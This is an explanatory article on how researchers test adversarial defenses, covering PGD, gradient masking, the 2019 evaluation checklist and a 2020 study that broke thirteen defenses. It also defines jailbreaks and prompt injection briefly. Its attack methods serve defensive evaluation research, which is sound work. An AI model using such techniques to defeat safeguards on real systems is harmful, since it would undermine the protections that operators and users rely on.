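# Checklists for evaluating adversarial defenses, from image classifiers to language models

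## Why did researchers need written rules for testing defenses?

Machine learning models that do well on ordinary inputs can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. A defense is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2014, mostly for image classifiers, and others soon broke most of them. In 2019 nine researchers published a checklist for testing defenses. A year later four researchers broke thirteen more defenses, although nearly all the people who proposed them had first tried to attack their own work.

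### One image and one attacker

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the photograph's pixels by a tiny amount, and GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A person sees no difference between the two pictures.

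The change to each pixel value was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. That number is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers write the budget as ε (epsilon) and specify how they measure it. Here the measure is L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Another common measure is L2, the straight-line distance between two images, which researchers often report as "distortion".

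Random noise of the same size would have done very little, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error that training reduces. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, and they moved every pixel by ε in the direction that does. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A small colour photograph from the standard CIFAR-10 set has 3,072 values and a handwritten digit from the MNIST set has 784, so with weights of similar size, the same ε shifts the output about four times as far for the photograph.

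Computing this gradient directly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, while one who sees only the model's outputs has black-box access.

Goodfellow's method takes a single step, and speed was its purpose. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones:

x_new = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here x is the current image, y its true label, L the loss and α the step size. "Proj" moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD. With that budget, if a pixel has the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change it to anything from 112 to 128. If the attack starts at a random point, 117, and the gradient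 points upward every time, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it stays on the seventh step. The other 3,071 values in the image change at the same time, and the attack recomputes the gradient after each step. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack on image models, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

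### What a failed attack leaves open

Any claim about a defense depends on a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Suppose researchers claim that a defense has 50% accuracy against white-box attackers with a budget of 8. This means that for half of the test images, no permitted alteration changes the label. Within that budget, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so the picture can have up to 17 to the power of 3,072 versions, a number about 3,780 digits long. The claim covers all of these versions, but a PGD attack tests only a few dozen or a few thousand.

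One altered version of a picture that fools the model is enough to show that the model is vulnerable on that picture, but a failed attack reveals little about the versions it did not try. Accuracy under one attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under a better one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the checklist mentioned above, because the defender must show that no attack works. Random testing does not help much, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs.

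A mathematical proof can rule out every attack that changes an image by less than a set amount, and such proofs exist for some networks. But in 2019 they covered only small changes, and only the particular images that had been checked. The best defenses without proofs often seemed orders of magnitude stronger, though that strength was estimated from attacks that had failed.

Attacks can also fail against a model that isn't robust. The attacker may have stopped too early or picked a poor step size. The defense may also have made the gradients useless to the attack without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier sees it. A very small change almost always disappears in the rounding, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, but a change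 that moves enough pixels across a rounding threshold may still fool the classifier.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it. She computes the gradient as if the rounding step were missing, then checks each candidate image on the complete system. This is an adaptive attack, which someone designs to defeat a defense after it is fixed, knowing how it works. A static test set, by contrast, is a fixed collection of attack inputs that predates the defense and that evaluators reuse unchanged. A good score on a static set shows only that the defense stops attacks that existed before it.

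Language models brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to make the model produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside data, such as a web page or an email, that make the model act against its user's intent. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds. For example, an attack that gets answers to 30 of 200 forbidden requests has a success rate of 15%. The rate depends on the attack as much as on the defense, so a more patient attacker may achieve a higher one.

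### The breaks of 2017 and 2018

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in place, because Carlini and Wagner used their stronger iterative attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). One detector that read the network's inner layers had flagged 99% of the examples from simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack it flagged 81%, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew each detector in full evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

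One of the ten defenses was harder to break than the others. It runs the classifier repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and flags any input on which the answers vary. The first adaptive attack, built on a recipe that had beaten other detectors, failed because the detector still flagged 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly reported that the defense worked. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their attack's objective. The detector's score came from the network's output probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting could balance evading the detector against keeping the change small. They switched to an objective that rewards the wrong label in many fixed copies of the random network at once, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did raise the distortion needed on CIFAR-10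 about fivefold, though the changes were still invisible to people, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten not completely broken.

The paper ends with five recommendations: use a strong attack, show that white-box attacks fail, report both false and true positive rates, test on more than MNIST, and release the code. According to Carlini and Wagner, most of the papers they evaluated had followed none of these. The warning about MNIST came from one detector that worked there because the border pixels of clean digits are nearly always zero and those of adversarial digits are not. This difference was an accident of how the dataset was made, and it vanished on CIFAR-10. Code for seven of the ten detectors was not released, even on request.

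*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defenses makes a strong one, and defeated all three combinations it tried. The first, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on coarser and blurrier versions. It had a reported detection accuracy of 99.74% against attackers unaware of it, but an adaptive attack succeeded on every image tried. The second, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, did no better. The third combined three separately designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the average distortion needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which people still cannot see.

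He and his co-authors suggest that combining detectors adds little because an example built against one often fools the others. Their figures support this only in part. For two of the three detectors, examples built against either one fooled the third more than 90% of the time, but examples built against the third fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. The samples were also small, with 100 images per dataset before filtering. The main result does not depend on this explanation, because the attack on the combined system worked.

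Gradient masking became famous the next year, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the defense's design. The three researchers completely circumvented six of the seven. They partially circumvented the other, Defense-GAN, which redraws an image with a generative model before classifying it; their attack succeeded 45% of the time. The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. The better one, from Madry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 8 on a scale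 from 0 to 255.

Some of the warning signs were in the defenders' results. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which breaks the gradient. The paper that introduced it combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. With a usable gradient, Athalye and his colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. Another defense resized and padded each image at random. The paper that introduced it dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over such choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

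Athalye and colleagues drew a list of symptoms of masking from such cases. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It is also likely if allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate, or if an attack with no limit on perturbation size still falls short of 100%. In the paper's discussion section, they advise researchers to state a realistic threat model, make claims specific enough to test, and attack the finished defense adaptively, repeating this after every modification. They also advise against artificially capping the attacker's computing time, because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defense more robust. They note that much of this advice had appeared in earlier work. It therefore existed by 2018, but at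 the end of papers that were mainly about breaking defenses.

### More adaptive tests, and two documents about them

The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper cites the studies of ten detectors and nine ICLR defenses for the first two figures, so the trend is based on small samples chosen for other purposes. Athalye's group noted that all nine ICLR papers argued that their methods withstood adaptive attackers, so the one third presumably counts only those that made a serious attempt to test this.

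The checklist appeared in February 2019, in the middle of this change. Its nine authors were Nicholas Carlini, Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain, Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, and Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber of the University of Tübingen. The group included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. They cited seventeen papers from 2016 to 2019 to support their complaint that most proposed defenses soon turn out to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. They said they aimed to give practical advice to researchers who build defenses and to the readers and reviewers who judge the results. Half of the document sets out principles, and the other half gives the checklist and the reasons for it. They called it a living document, put the source text online and invited others to improve it.

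The checklist also corrects a misuse of earlier work. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker unaware of them, but only to show that some failed even then. In the checklist, they say they regret not making this explicit and ask others to stop citing the 2017 paper as support for testing against such an attacker.

Tramèr, then at Stanford, wrote the 2020 study with Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, who had all helped write the checklist. The complaint had changed by then. Defenders now ran adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defense without refitting it to the new one. The four suspected that papers like their own were partly to blame, since these usually presented the final successful attack and left out how it was found. So they chose thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and described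 their work on each, from first reading the paper, through the hypotheses they tested, to the attack that worked. Existing tools were enough for all thirteen, so they concluded that the problem was how defenders ran their evaluations, not a lack of attack techniques. They also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs an attack fitted to it.

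## What does the 2019 checklist ask an evaluator to do?

Before running any attack, an evaluator has to decide what the defense should withstand, which depends on why it was built. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying defenses: to stop a real attacker, to find the worst case that could occur by chance, and to compare machine perception with human perception. A team protecting a spam filter from spammers who can't see the model needs a different test from a team measuring the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system, but both need a threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image.

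### The threat model

Attackers can have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label the attacker chose. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about the reverse.

The attacker's capabilities need limits too, because an unlimited attacker could ignore the input and alter the model's weights. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget under L∞ or L2. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, L0 often fits better because it counts how many features change. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, but the altered program must still work as malware. Carlini and his co-authors acknowledge that an attacker who can only make small changes to pixels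 is a poor match for real threats. They defend the setting because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against a realistic attack.

The checklist follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. This applies even to defenses that claim only black-box robustness. Athalye and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

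A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if she can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Drawing new random numbers for every input is acceptable, but adding the same secret random vector to every output is not, because an attacker who knows what an output would have been without the vector can recover it by subtraction.

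The threat model also applies to people who attack the defense. If the designers claim robustness to changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5, an attacker has to find adversarial examples within that limit to break the defense. Examples that meet a different limit, such as an L∞ norm below 0.1, may show that the defense has little practical value. Carlini and colleagues call such work important, but they don't count it as a break because the designers never claimed to stop that attack.

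### Two definitions of robustness

With goals and limits fixed, robustness becomes a quantity that someone could in principle compute. The checklist gives two common definitions. One is the worst-case loss within a budget:

E over (x, y) [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is an input with true label y, f is the model, L is the loss, D is the distance measure and E is the average over the data. For each input, the attacker picks the permitted alteration x′ that hurts the model most. The other definition drops the budget and asks how far the attacker has to go:

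E over (x, y) [ min over x′ in A(x, y) of D(x, x′) ]

A(x, y) is the set of inputs that count as adversarial for x. In an untargeted attack, it contains every x′ for which f(x′) differs from y. Researchers often report the median distance from an input to its adversarial set instead of the mean.

Suppose a test has three images whose nearest adversarial examples lie at L∞ distances of 2, 6 and 13 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with a budget of 8 can fool the model on two of the three, so worst-case accuracy is 33%. The mean minimum distance is 7 and the median is 6. If the evaluator uses a slightly weak attack that finds an example for the second image only at distance 9, she would report 67% accuracy and a mean distance of 8, which both overstate the defense's robustness.

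Evaluators can rarely compute either quantity exactly, so they use an attack to approximate the true worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a designer may then improve a defense's results against that attack without improving the true worst case. They used gradient-free optimization methods as attacks and cut the accuracy of several recent defenses to near zero.

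### Twenty-five items in three tiers

Carlini and his co-authors sorted their specific advice into three tiers. A mistake on a top-tier item probably ruins the evaluation. A mistake on a middle-tier item can also hide a weak defense, but some of these items don't apply to large categories of defenses. Items in the last tier apply to fewer evaluations.

| Severe flaws | Common pitfalls | Special cases |
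|---|---|---|
| Think, and don't follow the list mindlessly | Use attacks that really differ | Look for a provable guarantee |
| State a precise threat model | Try gradient-free and label-only attacks | Try random noise |
| Attack the defense adaptively | Transfer examples from a similar model | Run targeted and untargeted attacks |
| Release code and trained models | Average over the defense's randomness | Remove parts of the defense and attack again |
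| Report accuracy on clean inputs | Approximate steps that have no gradient | Try new attacks on weak models |
| Run basic sanity checks | Check that attacks have converged | Consider data other than images |
| Plot success against budget | Investigate and report attack settings | Count success per input |
| Check that adaptive attacks do best | Compare with earlier work | |
| Describe the attacks and their settings | Test general defenses more broadly | |

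The group included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations in which following that item would have exposed the fault. They don't say how often each fault occurred, so the ranking depends on their judgement.

### Attacking the whole defense

The adaptive attack matters most. Once the defense is final, its designers should ask which attacks could defeat it, then show that every plausible one fails. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page that the checklist replaced, explained why beating older attacks is not enough. He gave the example of a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places, which anyone can break by shifting the letters back. If its designer changes the shift to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is no safer. He added that the defenses in well over half of the 200 or more defense papers then online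 already stopped attackers who used only existing methods, so one more such defense would be no advance.

An adaptive attack has to run against the complete defense. If a defense cleans each image before the classifier sees it, an attack on the classifier alone doesn't test the system that would be used. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), critics found this kind of fault in DeepSec, a software platform for comparing defenses, because it tested them with adversarial examples made against undefended models. The attack's loss function also has to fit the defense. If the classifier has a detector, for instance, the attacker needs to cause a wrong label without being flagged.

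Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with published attacks, such as PGD for L∞ and the 2016 attack by Carlini and Wagner for L2. Both were designed for ordinary networks, so their default settings may work poorly against a new defense. Goodfellow's single-step attack should never be the only one used. He and his co-authors devised it to illustrate a point about linearity, and a model can defeat it by having gradients that point in a useless direction close to each image. Designers who train a model on one attack also shouldn't test it with that attack alone, since the model may have adapted to it. Adding a nearly identical attack doesn't help. The basic iterative method, for example, is PGD without the random first step.

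Attacks that don't use the model's gradients serve mainly to detect gradient masking. Some estimate the gradient by querying the model on slightly different inputs and comparing its confidence scores. These fail if the defense hides or rounds the scores, so the checklist also calls for an attack that needs only the final label. One such attack, the Boundary Attack, moves an already misclassified image along the border between two labels and keeps only steps that leave the label wrong. It often finds examples as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do, but it needs far more queries. In 2019, gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomized models.

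A transfer attack also avoids using the defended model's gradients, because the evaluator builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the defense. The substitute should be as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. The same model without the defense is an obvious choice. Examples transfer better when the substitute misclassifies them with high confidence, and better still when they fool several substitutes at once.

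#### Randomness and missing gradients

If a defense makes random choices, the evaluator should average the gradient over several of them at each step. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The paper proposing a defense that switches off neurons at random had tested it with a single-step attack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it, averaging ten samples per step gave them a usable direction, and accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.031. To guard against lucky draws, they also measured accuracy when an image counted as successfully attacked only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten, and it was still below 10%.

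An example that fools a randomized defense under a moderate number of random settings often fools it under the rest, so a vast number of settings doesn't by itself make the defense vastly harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice and attacking that one version. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and measure how the success rate falls.

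For steps without a useful gradient, such as rounding, Athalye's group used a method named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It generalizes the trick of ignoring the rounding step: the attack keeps the real step for the model's output but substitutes a smooth approximation for the gradient. If g is a cleaning step whose output is close to its input, the approximation can be "no change", and the attack uses

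∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack needs more iterations. The attack should still use the real step to compute the output. When Athalye and his co-authors used the approximation for both the output and the gradient, the attack was completely ineffective against one defense and many times weaker against another. The checklist also says that designers should explain why they need a step without a gradient, and should show that their attack works on an undefended model that contains the same step.

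#### Testing the attack itself

Some items apply the same idea to the rest of the system. Designers often add components for reasons other than security, such as recovering accuracy lost to the defense. An evaluator can remove the protective components, keep the others and attack again. If the model still looks robust, one of the remaining components is probably making the attack fail. Likewise, if a constant is supposed to control the strength of the defense, a poor setting should leave the model vulnerable. Designers who combine several defensive techniques should explain why the combination helps.

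The evaluator should also test any new attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model made weak on purpose, before relying on it, since it is easy to write an attack that would never work on anything. She should try both targeted and untargeted versions. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but many of them only lower confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks raise confidence in a wrong one. In practice, trying each wrong label in turn sometimes succeeds where a single untargeted attempt fails.

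Designers who say that their method improves robustness in general should also test it on random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and increasing amounts of random noise, and they must not train on these tests. An evaluator can check rotations by brute force, so masked gradients can't distort the result. Designers should also say whether the method works only on images. Audio is the easiest other domain to try because, like an image, it consists of many nearly continuous values. Defenses are often harder to carry over to text because it is made of discrete symbols.

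Where a design allows a proof of robustness, Carlini and his co-authors prefer the proof to any number of failed attacks. They put proofs in the last tier of the checklist because a proof usually requires a network designed with it in mind.

### Sanity checks

The evaluator knows in advance what result a sanity check should give. If she gets a different result, something is wrong with the evaluation, and she doesn't yet know how robust the defense is.

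An attack that takes many steps should beat an attack that takes one. If it doesn't, the longer attack may be stuck at a point where every small move makes its objective worse, or its steps may be too large. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the objective over the course of the attack for a single input. It should improve at almost every step, and if it fluctuates, a smaller step size may help.

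A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, because every change allowed under a budget of 4 is also allowed under a budget of 8. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing examples that it found with a smaller budget.

At high distortion, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey square, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle. A classifier can't tell identical squares apart, so with ten equally common classes it can get at most 10% right. A reported accuracy of 40% at that budget means the attack is faulty. A similar limit exists for MNIST digits under L2. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the median distortion needed to fool a defense can't be above 9.

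With no limit on the perturbation size, an attack's success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the image with a real example of another class, which an accurate model will label as that class. An attack that still fails on some images isn't working properly at any limit, and its failures under small limits reveal very little about the defense. Once an unbounded attack does reach 100%, its success rate is uninformative, so the evaluator should report the mean or median distance between the original and adversarial images instead.

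White-box attacks should beat black-box ones. If a gradient-free or transfer attack does better, as a transfer attack did against thermometer encoding, gradient masking is the likely cause. This should hold for each image as well as on average. An evaluator who finds images that only the black-box attack can break should look for what those images have in common, which may show how to fix the white-box attack. The adaptive attack should also do better than any generic one. If it doesn't, its author has adapted it badly.

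The simplest check on a gradient attack is to compare it with random noise. The checklist calls for at least 10,000 random changes per image, and the longer explanation suggests a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images. The search starts far from the original image and moves closer after each success. If it finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

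A plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget shows the results of several of these checks at once. One run of an attack that minimizes the perturbation is enough to draw it. In the earlier example with distances of 2, 6 and 13, accuracy starts at 100% and falls to 67%, 33% and zero as the budget passes each distance. PGD uses a fixed budget, so the evaluator must rerun it for each point on the curve, though a binary search on each image reduces the work.

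These checks catch only some faulty evaluations. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of symptoms might not cover every case of masking, and an attack can pass all the comparisons even though a better one has yet to be found.

### Steps, restarts and settings

An attack that stops too early makes a defense look stronger than it is. The evaluator should therefore plot the success rate against the number of steps, at least for a few inputs, and run the attack until the curve is flat. Attacks need more steps when the budget is larger or the step size is smaller, and halving the step size roughly doubles the number. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 1, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, according to Carlini and colleagues. Black-box attacks may take more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box case required a million steps.

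A simpler test is to double the number of steps. If 500 steps break 60 of 100 images and 1,000 steps break 72, the attack hadn't finished at 500, and the evaluator should double again. If both break 60, 500 steps are probably enough. The test isn't conclusive, because an attack from the same starting point may get stuck in the same place even with more steps.

Random restarts deal with that problem. The evaluator starts the attack from several random points within the budget and keeps the best result. Ten starting points had worked well in earlier studies, and a random start can also reduce the distortion an attack needs by about 10%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) shows why default settings are risky. Mosbach and his co-authors tested methods that train a model by constraining its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Two of these methods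 made the loss surface harder for gradient attacks to search but added no robustness. They recommend many restarts and a grid search, which systematically tries combinations of PGD settings.

A later revision of the checklist, in the group's online repository *adv eval paper*, gives these rules more weight by adding convergence and sufficient restarts to the sanity checks in the top tier. It also suggests doubling the restarts, for example from 10 to 20, and tracking the loss as well as the success rate. The loss can keep rising after the success rate seems to have levelled off, because an attack may be getting closer to fooling the model on many images without yet succeeding on any of them.

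The revision also expands on the advice against capping the attacker's computing time. Nobody can enforce a cap of 100 steps, and an attacker usually has no economic reason to stop there. A proof that every attack needs at least 2^30 (about a billion) gradient computations could be interesting, but the group knew of no defense with such a guarantee.

For other settings, the checklist advises evaluators to choose the stronger option when in doubt and to report how they chose. Different settings can change the success rate by orders of magnitude.

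### Counting success per input

An evaluator who has run several attacks has to combine the results. Suppose the model classifies ten inputs correctly before any attack. Within the same budget, attack A makes it misclassify inputs 1 to 4, attack B inputs 4 to 7, and attack C inputs 7 to 9. In the table, 1 means the model is still right and 0 means it is wrong.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
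|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Attack C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

Averaging the three accuracies gives 63%, and reporting only the best single attack gives 60%. But an attacker with the weights can try all three on each input and use whichever works, which leaves the model right on input 10 alone. The correct figure is 10%. Written as a rule, with f(a(x)) equal to 1 if the model is still right on input x after attack a, the evaluator should report

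mean over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

The order matters. Taking the mean for each attack first and then the minimum gives the 60%.

The gap is usually much smaller than in this example. Carlini and colleagues say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input result. They still prefer the per-input figure because it can never be higher than the figure for any single attack, and because it avoids unhelpful comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y. With one number for each defense, a reader can see which is stronger, provided both numbers were measured under the same threat model.

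The rule also covers restarts, since each restart is in effect another attack. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, runs PGD several times and keeps the strongest adversarial example for each image. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, critics objected that DeepSec instead reported robustness as an average.

### What to publish

A defense can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the paper should report accuracy when nobody is attacking. If attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, even a small loss of this accuracy may be too much. When a defense rejects suspicious inputs, a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. The checklist therefore calls for a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows this trade-off at every threshold.

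Designers should also release their source code and trained models. Even a careful evaluation can have a subtle flaw, and other researchers can look for it only if they have the system. An eight-page conference paper rarely describes a defense completely. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied the nine ICLR defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. The released model should be the one evaluated in the paper, and a single command should run the full defense on one input. Designers tend to write code that evaluates thousands of images quickly, but someone starting an attack mostly needs simple, correct code.

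The paper should describe the attacks and all their settings, especially the number of steps. A short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks is more useful than a long table of similar attacks that nobody adapted to the defense.

Comparisons with earlier defenses should use their results under the strongest known attacks. If a paper reported 99% accuracy for a defense and later researchers reduced it to 80%, the correct figure is 80%. In his 2018 recommendations, Carlini wrote that the most common comparison in the literature makes a related error. It compares a new defense's accuracy under fixed attacks with an older defense's accuracy under adaptive ones. Scoring 90% against fixed attacks doesn't make a new defense better than one that scored 10% against adaptive attacks. Earlier work is also a source of attacks, since whatever broke a similar defense will probably break the new one.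 Unmodified existing attacks have broken many defenses.

### The warning attached to the list

Carlini and colleagues call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy all of them. Adversarial training as developed by Madry's group was among the strongest defenses known in 2019, but the paper presenting it didn't meet every item. The paper did include all the tests for masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed, which suggests that a good evaluation can omit some items if it includes those that matter for the defense being evaluated.

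For this reason, the list opens with an instruction not to follow it mindlessly. The group asked readers not to use it as a procedure for running an evaluation or as a test of whether someone else's was good enough. A reviewer can ask about an unmet item, but meeting every item doesn't establish that the defense works. The group also expected the common mistakes to change and promised to update the list. They wanted other researchers to keep testing published defenses even if every designer followed all the advice. They estimated that only one paper at the time set out to re-evaluate existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

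## How were thirteen defenses broken after their authors had tried adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues carried out the kind of re-evaluation that the checklist had asked for. They chose defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, which meant that independent reviewers had found the defenses interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a different idea, so if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the researchers kept only one. They report on every defense they chose, including a few that turned out to fail alike, so they didn't leave out any that held up. But thirteen hand-picked cases can't show what share of all published defenses would fail.

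All thirteen papers claimed white-box robustness, and the four researchers attacked each defense under the threat model its designers had stated. They say almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but their case notes mention three papers without an explicit adaptive test, so the figure is closer to ten of thirteen. Code for every defense was public or available on request, a clear improvement on 2017.

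To teach readers how to find an attack on a new defense, the study describes each design and invites them to stop and think of one. It then reports the work in the order it happened, including failed experiments. In one case, the researchers first tried to minimize a detector's score directly, which was slow and didn't work. They then made the model's internal values match those of a real image from another class, which worked 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Afterward, they noticed a simpler version of the same idea, which always worked.

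### The themes

The study draws one general theme and six specific ones from the cases:

- T0: Keep the attack simple. Start with ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add parts only if that fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug.
- T1: Attack the whole defense. Include every component in the attack, especially any step that processes the input, and avoid extra loss terms unless they are necessary.
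- T2: Find the parts that matter. A complicated defense often depends on one or two components, and an attack on those can be both simpler and stronger.
- T3: Choose an objective that makes the attack easier. It may help to aim for one particular wrong label, or to imitate the internal values of a real image.
- T4: Use a consistent loss, meaning one where a higher value always makes a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can return an example that fails.
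- T5: Try different ways to optimize the loss, with enough steps and repeats. A gradient-free attack may do better when the gradients are poor.
- T6: Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training. If the attack used in training misses adversarial examples, the model won't resist a stronger attack.

T1 applies to seven of the thirteen cases, more than any other specific theme.

### An attack that stopped too early

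Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks to classify images together. An adversarial example made against one network often fools others, so the researchers trained the three to spread probability differently over the wrong labels while still favouring the right one. For a picture of a dog, each network might give "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first would spread the remaining 0.3 over car, frog and ship, the second over plane, truck and cat, and the third over bird, deer and horse. A change to the picture that raises the first network's probability for "frog" should then have little effect on the other two.

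The defense was tested with seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.01, it kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained normally.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that should mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. Some of the reported numbers also looked odd. The basic iterative method tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. The defense kept at least 30.4% accuracy under every iterative attack with a budget of 0.02, while an adversarially trained ensemble fell to 27.8% under one of them. They thought it unlikely that the defense was really more robust than adversarial training.

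The original attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can just reach the edge of its permitted range in ten steps. PGD starts each pixel at a random value, and a pixel that starts near one edge can get only about halfway to the other, which may be why PGD did worse.

The four first changed only PGD's settings. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Using more than 250 steps made no difference, so the attack had converged. Running it three times on each image brought accuracy down to 7%.

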